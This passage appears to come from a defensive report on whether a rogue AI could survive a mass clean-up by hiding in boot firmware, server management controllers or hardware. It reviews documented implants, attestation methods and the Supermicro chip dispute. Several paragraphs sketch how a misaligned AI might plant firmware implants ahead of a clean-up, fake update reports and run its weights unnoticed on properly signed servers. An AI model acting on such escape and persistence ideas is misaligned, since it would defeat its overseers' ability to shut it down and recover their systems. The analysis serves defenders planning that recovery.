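| Equation Group's disk implant | 2015 | Kaspersky | Firmware of the hard disk | A few | New disk |
| LoJax | 2018 | ESET | SPI flash | At least one confirmed machine, in a campaign mostly against governments | Reflash or new motherboard |
| MosaicRegressor | 2020 | Kaspersky | SPI flash | Two, among several dozen victims of the wider campaign | Reflash or new motherboard |
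| MoonBounce | 2022 | Kaspersky | SPI flash | One machine | Reflash or new motherboard |
| CosmicStrand | 2022, with an early version in 2017 | Kaspersky, after Qihoo 360 | SPI flash | A few private individuals in four countries | Reflash or new motherboard, then reinstall Windows |
| BlackLotus | On sale in 2022, analysed in 2023 | ESET made the 2023 analysis | EFI system partition | None publicly named | Wipe or replace the disk, and delete the added key |
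| HybridPetya | 2025 | ESET | EFI system partition | None known | Wipe or replace the disk, and restore files from backup |
| BlackX | 2026 | Kaspersky | EFI system partition | Diplomatic organisations in three Central Asian countries | Wipe or replace the disk, and delete the added key |

### Why so few cases are public

In its account of MosaicRegressor, Kaspersky says implants in boot firmware are rarely found, partly because they are hard to install and partly because security companies can see little of the attacks on firmware. Attackers also risk exposing a valuable tool each time they use it.

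Poor detection must account for some of the gap. CosmicStrand had probably been in use for more than five years before Kaspersky described it. The discoveries also came from the few companies that were looking, which could scan only their own customers' machines. CosmicStrand's known victims all used Kaspersky's free product, which may reflect who had the scanner as much as whom the attackers wanted. SecurityWeek called MoonBounce's link to a Chinese group an ominous sign that firmware implants "may already be widespread".

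But implants can't be very common on the computers that these companies scan. If one in 10,000 computers had an implant and scanners recognised only a tenth of the implants, a scan of ten million computers would still find about 100, far more than the companies have reported. This reasoning doesn't apply to a foreign ministry that runs no such scanner, and a ministry is a more likely target than a household.

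The campaigns suggest that attackers often had little need for firmware implants. The attackers behind MosaicRegressor had a firmware implant but apparently used it on only two of several dozen victims. MoonBounce was on one machine in a network where the attackers had ordinary malware on several others. Unsuitable hardware may explain part of this pattern, since ESET thought Sednit installed its firmware module only where it could, and only in important organisations. The Equation Group could attack the firmware of disks from several manufacturers, yet Kaspersky found few victims of this attack.

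Firmware implants are probably rare on ordinary computers, but many more could be undiscovered on the computers of governments and other espionage targets. Spies who lose one machine can often get in through another, and they know that most defenders will stop at reimaging. An AI that expected a worldwide clean-up would have a much stronger reason to put implants in firmware beforehand. Past attackers' restraint is therefore weak evidence about what an AI would try. The technical obstacles they met are more informative, because an AI would meet them too.

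### Covering many models at once

The LoJax module could in principle work on many computers, but ESET found that Sednit had customised its installation tool for one particular firmware image. To infect another model, an attacker would need a way past that model's write protection and an altered image that still started the machine. The work therefore grows with the number of firmware versions, but an attacker can reuse each solution on every identical machine. Kaspersky suspected that the attackers behind CosmicStrand had automated their changes to the firmware, but it found the implant only on boards with the H81 chipset.

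This variety protects the world's computers as a whole better than it protects a data centre. An office may have dozens of models of laptop and desktop, while a data centre may have 10,000 identical servers with the same firmware. An AI needs powerful servers to run its weights, so the machines most useful to it may also take the least work per machine to infect.

An error in boot firmware can leave a computer unable to start, so an AI that altered the firmware of many computers would risk exposing its implants. If it altered 100,000 computers and 1% failed, the owners would have 1,000 failed computers to investigate, and anyone who found the cause could look for the same change in the other 99,000.

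A flaw in code that many manufacturers share could reduce the work. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and Google found such a flaw in EDK II, an open-source toolkit that many companies use to build their UEFI firmware. According to TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*, repairs could take months for most servers because each firmware maker has to patch its own product and distribute the update. The fix became public before a coordinated announcement planned for January 2027, so attackers had a chance to study it. TechRadar knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

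According to the Albanian news report *Defekt kritik në firmware-in UEFI lejon ekzekutimin e kodit*, this flaw affects only computers that start over a network, and Intel knew of no affected product among those it still supported. An attacker who wanted to run code through it would also have to know the exact build of the firmware. Even then, code that ran during one start would not necessarily be stored in the flash chip. A shared flaw can thus open many models to attack, but the attacker still has to do the work that each model requires.

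Bootkits on the disk depend much less on particular hardware than flash-chip implants do. ESET (2026) found 11 old startup programs, signed by Microsoft, that attackers could use to get past Secure Boot on most UEFI computers. Attackers could bring their own copies of the programs, so the victim's operating system didn't matter. Microsoft has since revoked the programs, but computers that haven't received the revocation remain exposed. An AI could probably spread a bootkit far more widely than a flash-chip implant, but defenders could remove it by wiping the disk, which they would probably do anyway.

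Hardware variety slows defenders as well, because they need a clean firmware image for every model. If an organisation has 10,000 suspect computers and each takes half an hour to reflash by hand, the job takes 5,000 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks for 50 technicians. Many organisations can update firmware remotely and much faster, but only if the intruder doesn't control the software that delivers the update.

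## Compromise of server management controllers

Like boot firmware, the firmware of a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can hold an implant that survives reimaging. An implant there would be especially useful to an intruder because a BMC's purpose is to control the server from outside.

### What the controller can do

Administrators can use a BMC to remotely switch a server on or off, view its screen, type on its keyboard, update its boot firmware and install a new operating system. According to Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), a BMC needs continual access to the server's files and memory to do this work, and it can also send data to outside networks. Eclypsium has a commercial interest because it sells firmware security products, but server makers describe the BMC's abilities similarly.

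A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage and network connection. According to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*, it also has its own power, so it keeps running when someone shuts the server down. Unplugging the server stops the BMC, but an implant would remain in the BMC's flash chip and run again when the power returned.

Reimaging a server doesn't change its BMC's firmware, which isn't stored on the server's disk. Administrators often reimage servers through the BMC, so an intruder who controls it could tamper with the new installation or wait until it finished.

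An intruder can also move in the other direction, from the server to its BMC. Software on the server can send commands to the BMC over internal connections that require no password. The main obstacle to replacing the BMC's firmware this way is the BMC's check that the new firmware carries the maker's digital signature. In 2019, Eclypsium noted that some BMCs did not make this check.

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is far too small to run a large AI model. An AI could use one only to get back into the server or to leave behind simple malicious code that works without further direction from the AI.

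### iLOBleed

In December 2021 the Tehran security company Amnpardaz reported an implant of this kind in real attacks. It called the malware iLOBleed, after iLO, the BMC that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) builds into its servers. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers hid a malicious module in the iLO firmware. The victims were unnamed organisations in Iran. Amnpardaz did not identify the attackers or establish how they had installed the module.

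The malware blocked firmware updates and hid this. When an administrator tried to install a new version, the update appeared to finish normally, with the right messages, log entries and version number, but the old firmware stayed in place. Owners who tried to patch a server could therefore believe they had fixed it when it was still infected.

The attackers had overlooked HPE's redesign of the iLO login page, so an infected server could report version 2.55 while still showing the page from version 2.30. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* reports that Amnpardaz considered this mismatch the best way to spot the malware but warned that the attackers could correct it.

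The attackers had also drawn attention to themselves by wiping the servers' disks. They set the malware to repeat the wipe at intervals, apparently so that a server would lose its data again after its owners reinstalled the operating system. Amnpardaz called it a "blatant mistake" to use such costly malware for destruction, because this made discovery more likely.

An AI could use such an implant to prolong a disruption. Each reinstallation would fail after a while, and the AI would need to keep control of only the BMC. But an engineer who saw the same server fail three times after clean installations would have good reason to look below the operating system.

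HPE (2022) replied that the attackers had used a flaw it fixed in 2017 and that only the fourth generation, iLO 4, was affected. In the HPE forum thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), someone writing for Amnpardaz warned that servers with the latest updates could still be infected. If the malware had arrived before the update, the update might never have been installed. Many servers also accepted older firmware, so an intruder could bring back a flaw that an update had removed. Servers with iLO 5 had a setting to prevent this, but it was off by default. The post said that owners had no trusted way to verify the firmware. Amnpardaz published a free scanner later that month.

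Many owners had not updated at all. Eclypsium found 7,799 iLO controllers reachable from the internet, and 5,126 of them were iLO 4. The login screens of 44 showed obvious signs of ransomware.

### An altered controller on a rented server

Cloud companies often rent a whole physical server to one customer and later to another. Eclypsium tested whether an implant in the server's management controller (BMC) could pass from one customer to the next, and named the weakness Cloudborne.

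Researchers rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud service and noted its serial number. They changed a single bit of the firmware on its baseboard management controller (BMC), inside a comment that didn't affect how the firmware ran, and added an administrator account to the BMC. Then they returned the server and rented others from a different customer account until they got the same one back. They had chosen a data centre with few servers of that type, which made it easier to get the same server again.

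IBM's clean-up removed the extra account but left the altered firmware in place, along with the BMC's logs and main password. The test showed that a firmware change could survive from one customer to the next, but the researchers did not install a working implant.

Barth reports in *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* that IBM called the problem low severity. The company had found no sign of malicious use, and it argued that the BMC's limited processing power and memory made such attacks difficult. It also kept each customer's BMCs on a private network. Eclypsium rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, because a BMC has more control over the server than the operating system does. The later iLOBleed case weakens IBM's argument about processing power, because that malware needed very little to destroy a server's data repeatedly. The private networks are a better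 argument, because they make it harder for an attacker to spread from one customer's BMC to another's.

In *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019), IBM said it would reflash every BMC with factory firmware before renting the server out again, even if the BMC reported up-to-date firmware. IBM also said it would erase the logs and create new passwords between customers.

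In Ånestrand's scenario, rogue AIs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. If such an AI could leave implants in the BMCs, the cloud company could not fully evict it by closing its account and wiping the disks. Routinely reflashing the BMCs would remove most of the danger, provided the company did not rely on the suspect BMC to do it, because a compromised BMC can report an update that never took place, as iLOBleed demonstrated.

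### The AMI flaw on CISA's list

Many server makers buy their BMC software from another company. One of the largest suppliers is AMI, which makes MegaRAC. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a MegaRAC flaw that let anyone who could reach a vulnerable BMC's management interface take control without a password. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reported about 1,000 potentially vulnerable BMCs exposed to the internet and no attacks known at the time.

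That June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing "evidence of active exploitation". US civilian agencies had three weeks to fix it. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue.

CISA did not publish its evidence. BeyondMachines' *CISA warns that AMI MegaRAC Vulnerability that enables server takeover is actively* reported at the time that there were no details about who was exploiting the flaw, how, or on what scale. The catalogue entry is good evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but it doesn't establish that anyone left an implant. Intruders could have used the BMC briefly to get into the server and then moved on.

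The possible damage goes well beyond what anyone has reported. Eclypsium's *BMC&C*, on two related AMI flaws from 2023, warns that an intruder could make servers restart endlessly while locking administrators out of the BMCs. The intruder might use one compromised BMC to send the same command to every vulnerable BMC on its management network. Eclypsium also cites a separate experiment in which two researchers used malicious software to permanently disable two server processors. BMCs might therefore be more useful to an AI that wanted one decisive disruption than to an AI that wanted to stay hidden, because defenders would have to replace the damaged parts.

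### Supermicro's firmware checks

A BMC that accepts only firmware signed by its maker should be much harder to infect. The security company Binarly examined how Supermicro, a large American server maker, performs that check. (Bloomberg's disputed claims about hidden chips on Supermicro boards are a separate matter.)

Researchers at Nvidia found a way past the check, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how Binarly got past the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. On one motherboard, the BMC also had a root of trust, a component meant to guarantee that only genuine firmware runs. It checked only the first stage of the BMC's startup, so altered code in later stages still ran.

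Supermicro fixed both flaws, but Binarly bypassed those fixes too. Supermicro released another set in January 2026. After more than a year and three rounds of patches, Ivanov (2026) judged in *Have you patched?* that the latest fixes worked. He cautioned, however, that Supermicro had not changed its signing keys and that, on one motherboard, the new check ran in a part of the BMC that an intruder with full control could alter.

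These findings show only that such a compromise is possible. CISA's assessment, recorded in GCVE (2025), lists exploitation of the first 2025 flaw as "none". The two 2025 flaws have severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025), partly because an attacker first needs administrator access to the BMC. That requirement is less reassuring for persistence, because an intruder who already had administrator access could use such a flaw to keep it after defenders changed every password.

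Another flaw of this type appeared in 2026 in the BMC update process of IBM's Power servers. According to IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-18849*, an attacker with administrator access to the BMC could run code under specific conditions. This notice too describes a possible attack rather than an actual one.

### Shared software and the servers that run AI

Hardware variety helps protect against boot-firmware implants, but shared software for baseboard management controllers (BMCs) weakens that protection. SecurityWeek reports that AMI's BMC products are in millions of devices, from makers including Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Huawei and Nvidia. A single flaw in AMI's code can therefore expose otherwise different servers to attack.

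Differences between servers still give some protection, though. When SecurityWeek reported on the 2025 flaw, Eclypsium had confirmed it only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. Makers modify the software, and an implant that works in one model's firmware may fail in another's. An AI could probably break into BMCs from many makers much faster than it could leave working implants in all of them.

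Skilled attackers have also had a chance to study AMI's code. In 2022 Eclypsium found a copy online after a ransomware attack on Gigabyte, one of AMI's partners. Eclypsium said its researchers needed only hours to develop working attacks from their analysis.

A fix from AMI has to go through the server makers, who each build it into their own update, and each owner then has to take servers out of service to install it.

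Data centres that run AI models are especially exposed because they manage thousands of identical servers through their BMCs, which also monitor the temperature and power use of the graphics processors. Operators can limit what a model can do on its server, and normally would not give it administrator rights. But if a misaligned model obtained those rights, it could reach the BMC through the server's internal connection, without breaking into the management network from outside.

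Defenders also use BMCs to repair many servers at once, and they would lose that ability if the BMCs were compromised. Eclypsium says that removing a BMC implant can require special equipment and even soldering, depending on the maker. If each server took two hours, rather than the half-hour assumed earlier for reflashing by hand, 50 technicians would need ten weeks to repair 10,000 servers. The data centre's owners could leave the servers unplugged until they were repaired, so an AI that depended on them would lose the use of them in the meantime.

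### How defenders protect the controllers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published joint guidance on BMCs in June 2023. In announcing it, CISA (2023) said that owners often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another).

The guidance recommends a separate network for BMCs that only administrators can reach. A CISA directive from the same month requires US civilian agencies to take BMC interfaces off the public internet or put strict access controls in front of them. These measures would have stopped an outsider from using the AMI flaw over the internet, but they do not stop an intruder who has taken over the server's operating system, because the internal connection to the BMC remains. Amnpardaz similarly noted that attackers could infect iLO even with its network cable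 disconnected.

Regular updates work best before an intrusion. Afterward, defenders can't rely on the version number the BMC reports, and in Supermicro's case even a genuine update left the BMC vulnerable.

Integrity checks, the guidance's other main measure, compare the firmware with a known good copy, so they can expose an implant that an update would miss. The result is trustworthy only if the check does not depend on the BMC's own software. Some BMCs report measurements of their firmware to a separate security chip. On older servers without one, technicians may have to read the BMC's flash chip directly.

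## Checking what a machine boots: secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation

After defenders reimage a server and reflash its chips, they need evidence that it starts only the software they chose. The iLOBleed case showed that they can't rely on the version numbers the server reports.

Three checks give better evidence of what a machine boots. Secure boot refuses to run code that lacks an approved signature. Measured boot lets the code run but first records a fingerprint of each component. Remote attestation sends a signed copy of that record to another machine, the verifier, which compares it with the expected values.

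### What secure boot covers

A software maker signs a program with a private key, and any computer with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the program since. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes secure boot in general as a chain of such checks that runs from power-on until the kernel (the core of the operating system) has loaded. If a check fails, the machine restarts and returns to a known saved state.

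A draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) describes UEFI Secure Boot, the form of secure boot on most PCs, as a set of settings that control which third-party code the boot firmware will run, such as the Windows or Linux loader on the disk. Because the boot firmware does the checking, Secure Boot cannot check the boot firmware itself.

When ESET published its LoJax findings in 2018, it said that Secure Boot could have blocked the implant because the malicious module was not properly signed. ESET later corrected this advice because LoJax was itself part of the boot firmware.

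Catching LoJax requires checking the flash chip's contents before they run. On many Intel machines, a feature called Boot Guard can make the processor check the first block of the boot firmware, and that block then has to check the rest. *Signed Recovery*, a documentation page for the EDK II firmware toolkit, lists both checks as ways to detect altered firmware. LoJax's module was outside that first block, so Boot Guard would have helped only if the manufacturer had switched it on and the first block had checked the rest.

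### How measured boot keeps its record

Most modern computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that holds the record for measured boot. According to Perito and Tsudik, the process begins with a small piece of code that nobody can change. This code takes a fingerprint of the boot firmware, stores it in the TPM and starts the firmware. The firmware does the same for the loader, and the loader for the kernel. Measured boot doesn't stop an altered component from running, so someone has to check the record afterwards.

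The TPM combines the fingerprints in a register, using one rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. The register resets to zero when the machine restarts.

Real TPMs use hash functions such as SHA-256, but a simpler function can show how the rule works. In this example, H divides the joined number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The fingerprints of the firmware, loader and kernel are 41, 27 and 63, and an intruder who alters the loader changes its fingerprint from 27 to 58.

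| Component measured | Register after a normal start | Register with the altered loader |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware (41) | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Loader (27, or 58 if altered) | 4127 → 53 | 4158 → 84 |
| Kernel (63) | 5363 → 28 | 8463 → 24 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final value changes from 28 to 24. Software can add measurements to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the altered loader can't erase the evidence of its own change.

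The loader also measures the kernel, so it could still try to record a false value. With the toy function, recording 67 instead of 63 would bring the final value back to 28. SHA-256 has so many possible outputs that finding such a number is impractical.

The rule fails if the intruder controls the code that makes the first measurement. That code could record the fingerprint of clean firmware and then start the infected firmware, and all the later values would look right. The first code must therefore be unchangeable, or something in the hardware must check it.

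### Who knows the correct values

In remote attestation, the verifier sends the machine a fresh random number. The TPM signs this number together with its register values, using a key that ordinary software can't read. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying a report that the machine made before the infection. The verifier checks the signature, but it also needs to know which register values are correct.

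No single organisation knows all the expected values. The manufacturer knows the fingerprint of each firmware version, the operating system's maker knows the fingerprints of the loader and kernel, and the owner knows which settings and add-in cards a machine should have. Every update changes some of the values.

Suppose an organisation has 40 models of computer, with five firmware versions in use on each, and three loaders and four kernels in use across all of them. There are then 40 × 5 × 3 × 4, or 2,400, correct final values. If each machine also sends a log of its individual measurements, the verifier needs only 207 fingerprints: 200 for the firmware, three for the loaders and four for the kernels. It can detect a false log by applying the recording rule to the entries and comparing the result with the signed value.

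Even a short list of approved values goes out of date. If 1% of 10,000 servers report an unknown value because someone installed an update early, the team has to investigate 100 false alarms, and could miss a real implant that sets off an alarm at the same time. Teams that see many false alarms may start approving unknown values without checking where they came from.

The verifier also has to trust whoever put the signing key into the machine. Gligor and Woo (2019) point out in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* that a supplier may be in a country whose government can force it to disclose secrets. The verifier must also know which key belongs to which machine. Otherwise an infected computer could pass the verifier's random number to a clean one and send back the clean one's report.

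### NIST's three duties and the chips that carry them out

Under NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, SP 800-193 (Regenscheid, 2018), computer makers must protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and make it possible to recover quickly and securely. Detection alone can leave defenders with a server that they know is infected but can't repair.

Regenscheid's 2017 draft sorts computers into classes. In a *Protected* computer, every critical device (one the computer needs in order to start and work fully) guards its firmware, but some may be unable to restore it. In a *Recoverable* computer, every critical device can detect corruption and recover from it. A *Resilient* computer meets all the guidelines. A computer may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with their own firmware, including, according to the draft, in some fans and power supplies.

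For an organisation with 10,000 infected servers, recovery is the most valuable of the duties. The earlier estimates of weeks of work assumed that technicians had to reflash each server by hand. If every server could restore its own firmware from a protected copy, technicians could avoid most of that work. But an intruder who could change that copy could make each recovery reinstall the implant.

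Each duty depends on a root of trust, the component that is assumed to be correct and from which all other checks start. Regenscheid says defenders have to trust it because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Manufacturers therefore make it unchangeable or verify any change to it, and often run it separately from everything else.

Google built a chip called Titan for this purpose and described it publicly in 2017. Titan sits between a server's boot flash chip and the components that read it. It keeps the server from starting until it has checked its own software and then the server's boot firmware. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is a similar chip with a public design. Outsiders can look for mistakes in the design, but a buyer still has to trust that the factory followed it.

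Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a design for a root of trust inside a larger chip, such as a processor or graphics processor. That matters for AI data centres, whose graphics processors have their own firmware. According to Lattice Semiconductor's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)*, Caliptra handles secure boot and attestation and leaves updates, protection and recovery to other devices. Lattice sells chips for those other jobs. A server with Caliptra could detect an altered graphics processor but have no way to repair it.

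A root of trust is only as useful as the checks that follow from it, and on the Supermicro motherboard described earlier, those checks stopped too soon.

### Leaked keys, malicious logos and old loaders

The documented failures of Secure Boot mostly come from poor management of keys and programs, while the mathematics of the signatures has remained sound. PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in 2024, is the clearest example. Each PC has a platform key, and whoever holds its private half can change which signatures the computer accepts. AMI supplied manufacturers with sample keys for testing, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Manufacturers were supposed to replace these keys but shipped hundreds of models without doing so, and the private half of one had leaked online. An intruder with that private key and administrator rights could make the affected computers accept a bootkit.

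To repair PKfail, manufacturers have to issue new firmware with a new key for each model, and owners have to install it. Regenscheid's 2017 draft had already warned that an attacker with a stolen signing key could sign firmware that damages devices or contains malware, so manufacturers need a way to replace the key. The simplest way is to include a new key whenever they update the rest of the firmware.

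LogoFAIL, another Binarly discovery, is a set of flaws in how firmware handles the logo shown when a computer starts. Many computers let the owner change this picture, and the firmware has to decode the image file to show it. In 2023 Binarly found that a malformed picture could exploit flaws in the decoders from the three main suppliers of PC firmware and make the firmware run an intruder's code. Secure Boot didn't check the picture because it was data rather than code, and Boot Guard didn't cover it either. The suppliers fixed their decoders, but each computer maker again had to build and distribute an update.

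The BlackLotus bootkit exploited a flaw in old Windows loaders. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2022, but the old loaders still had valid signatures, so BlackLotus could copy one onto a fully updated computer and exploit it there. To stop this, Microsoft had to revoke the old loaders, which means telling each computer to refuse them despite their signatures.

Revocation was slow because it can stop legitimate systems from starting. In 2023 Microsoft released the revocations but left them off by default, since a computer that applied them could no longer start from older installation discs, recovery drives and backups that used the revoked loaders. Three years later BlackX reportedly relied on the same flaw.

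Defenders most need old recovery drives and backups when recovering from a mass compromise, but some of these won't start if the revocations are applied first. If defenders wait, an intruder can use the old loaders to put a bootkit back. The safest course is to prepare new recovery drives before any attack and keep them offline.

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011 and began to expire in June 2026, with Notebookcheck reporting further expiries into October. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a computer without the 2023 replacements will still start and operate normally. But Microsoft warns elsewhere that it can no longer receive security fixes for the software that runs before Windows. If researchers find another flawed loader, such a computer may go on accepting it.

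Most personal computers receive the new certificates automatically, and the machines that miss them are likely to be ones that nobody maintains. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* reports that organisations should plan and test the change on servers, and that some machines need a firmware update from their manufacturer first. Windows 10 computers without extended support will not get the certificates, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*.

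### Proving a machine clean without trusting it

All the checks so far assume that some key or chip in the suspect machine is still trustworthy. Perito and Tsudik designed a method for cheap devices, such as wireless sensors, that have no security chip. It ensures that no malware can remain on the device, rather than trying to find it.

In their basic method, the verifier sends the device enough random data to fill all its writable memory, and the device sends the same data back. Random data can't be compressed, so if malware had kept even a small part of the memory, the device couldn't have stored all the data and its reply would be wrong. After a correct reply, the verifier loads clean software into a device that holds nothing else. Perito and Tsudik call this method a proof of secure erasure.

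Instead of sending all the data back, the device can reply with a short code calculated from it, using the last few bits it received as a key. Malware can't calculate the code as the data arrives, because the key comes last. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and calculating the code took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the method.

Perito and Tsudik also suggest a shortcut that checks only 512 of 5,120 blocks, chosen at random. If malware occupies 1% of the blocks, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.99^512, or about 99.4% (the paper prints 99.94%). If the malware fits in one 128-byte block, the chance is only about 10%, so the shortcut would be a poor choice against an intruder who expected it.

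Their proof rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker has changed only software.
- The verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has.
- A small part of the memory is read-only, and the program that does the erasing runs from there.
- The device can't get help from another machine during the test. Otherwise malware could store the random data elsewhere and fetch it when needed.

Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio to prevent outside help. Later researchers designed protocols that time many quick questions and answers, so that a distant helper can't reply fast enough. *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors* (Karame and Li, 2015) found that existing versions still took considerable time and energy, which is a problem for small devices.

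The main obstacle on a server would be its many small memories, in its disks, network cards and BMC, because the verifier would have to know about every one and be able to fill it. Speed would be a smaller problem, since filling 1 TB of memory and 30 TB of disks over a connection that carries 1.25 GB a second would take about seven hours.

Gligor and Woo wanted a stronger guarantee that an untrusted computer contains exactly the content its owner chose, one that holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and can break all ordinary encryption. Their method relies on malware having to take up either memory or time.

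The owner first fills the machine's memory with chosen content. A trusted device attached to the machine then sends random numbers that define a calculation over the whole of that memory:

H(v) = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) × xⁱ mod p

Here vᵢ is the i-th word of memory, sᵢ is a number derived from the random values, and ⊕ combines the two bit by bit. The number x is also random, and p is a large prime. Since every word affects the answer, the machine has to read them all. Gligor and Woo prove that, in their model of a computer, no program can do the calculation with less memory and time than the one they specify, except with probability at most 3/p, which is about 1 in 1.4 billion for the prime they used. So if the machine returns the correct answer on time, it has no room left for malware.

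The method still needs accurate specifications for the computer and all its device controllers, a source of true random numbers, and a verifier that the attacker can't tamper with. All the controllers must also do their calculations at the same time. If they took turns, an infected network card could wait until the processor had passed its check and then reinfect it.

In Gligor and Woo's preliminary measurements, the calculation took nearly 700 seconds for 512 MB of memory on a small 1 GHz computer. At that rate, a server with 1 TB would need more than two weeks, though a modern server would be much faster. Gligor and Woo did not build a complete system.

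In *TrustCheckpoints*, Doku and Dinda (2025) describe what they call the first working version. They tested a development board with an ARM processor and used a cheap microcontroller as the verifier. The board made 500 passes over 192 KB of fast memory in about 10 seconds. Malware would have to move into slower memory and back on each pass, and the small delays would add up. They report that they could reliably detect malware consisting of a single instruction.

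The prototype needed a fixed processor speed and other devices switched off, because ordinary variations in timing could hide the delay. The method also fails if a device that can write directly to memory is neither trustworthy nor verifiably off. Servers contain many devices with this kind of memory access, including network cards and graphics processors. Although the prototype is good evidence that the idea works on a simple board, it is only weak evidence that anyone could soon use it in a data centre.

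### What a clean result means after a mass compromise

Suppose an AI has been in most of an organisation's servers for a month and the defenders have reimaged and reflashed them. To use attestation, the defenders need a verifier and a list of correct values, neither of which the AI could have altered. A few machines that stayed offline throughout may be enough to serve as verifiers, because one verifier can check thousands of servers. The list should come from the makers or from an offline copy, because one compiled from the organisation's own servers during that month might include the fingerprint of the AI's implant.

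The order of checking matters too. Gligor and Woo warn that an infected machine that has not yet been checked can reinfect one that has already passed, then restart from a clean copy and pass as well. They give the espionage malware Duqu 2 as an example of similar movement between machines. Defenders can prevent this by keeping every server off the network until all have passed, but the organisation then goes without them for longer.

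If the root of trust is sound, a correct report is strong evidence that the machine started particular versions of the components it measured. The report gives no assurance about components the machine didn't measure, which may include the firmware of a disk or network card. It also covers only startup, so an intruder who breaks in later through a flaw in the running software won't appear in the boot record until something changes what the machine starts.

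Genuine software can also contain flaws. Firmware with the EDK II flaw that researchers found in 2026 has a valid signature and the expected fingerprint. A malicious update would have both too if an intruder had persuaded a supplier to sign it. These checks also don't detect stolen passwords.

A rogue AI might not need to alter the boot process. Ordinary software can load its weights on a server whose firmware and operating system are properly signed. Attestation could help defenders find servers where the AI had left an implant. They would have to find running copies of the AI by other means, unless they extended the record to everything a server loads and approved each item.

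Doku and Dinda argue that ordinary attestation can't show whether a machine is clean once an attacker has its secrets, so organisations facing skilled intruders end up replacing hardware. Erasure proofs and timed calculations might save them some of that expense, but only if the intruder changed nothing except software. Perito and Tsudik note that, in general, no software-based attestation works against an attacker who has modified the hardware.

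## The dispute over hidden chips in server supply chains

Defenders who reflash a chip or attest to a machine's software assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server motherboards. Such a chip would stay on the board even after defenders wiped the disks and rewrote all the firmware they knew about. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and eight years later nobody has publicly proved it.

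### What Bloomberg reported in 2018

Citing two unnamed officials, *The Big Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2018) said that operatives from a unit of China's People's Liberation Army had inserted the chips during manufacture. A single official said the attack had eventually affected almost 30 companies, including a major bank, government contractors and Apple.

The chips could supposedly give hidden access to any network that contained an altered server. According to the summary in The China Project's *Did China successfully hack hardware at the CIA, Apple, Amazon*, US investigators believed that China wanted long-term access to company secrets and government networks, and there was no sign of a plan to break anything.

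Bloomberg reported that Amazon and Apple had each found the chips in 2015. Amazon was then considering buying Elemental, a video company that used Supermicro servers. *Apple Denies Report Claiming Chinese Spies Planted Microchips in iCloud Servers* (2018) recounts the claim that Apple's security team noticed odd network activity and firmware problems around May. One insider said Apple then replaced all of its roughly 7,000 Supermicro servers within weeks.

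### The denials

Apple (2018) replied that it had investigated each time Bloomberg asked over the previous year and had found "absolutely no evidence" for the claims. Amazon's Steve Schmidt said the company had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro motherboards. According to Fortune (2018), Supermicro said it had never sold servers with malicious chips and that no customer had ever reported finding any to it. Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress and demanded a retraction, but Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

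Apple also guessed, in a passage that Supermicro quotes, that Bloomberg's sources had confused the matter with a 2016 incident, when Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. Apple stopped buying from Supermicro that year and blamed an unrelated, fairly minor security problem. A garbled account of the incident could explain why sources connected Apple and Supermicro with malware, but it would not explain the claims about Amazon.

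American and British officials sided with the companies. MacRumors' *Department of Homeland Security Has 'No Reason to Doubt' Apple's Denial* (2018) reports the American position, and Britain's cyber security agency used almost the same words. These statements add only a little evidence, because an agency can have no reason to doubt a company without having examined its servers. The companies' denials are stronger evidence because they were specific and on the record, and a false letter to Congress would have carried serious legal risk.

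An audit that Supermicro commissioned found no malicious chips, according to *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. The company moved its manufacturing out of China anyway. Some US agencies kept buying its products, reportedly for unclassified work.

### The 2021 follow-up

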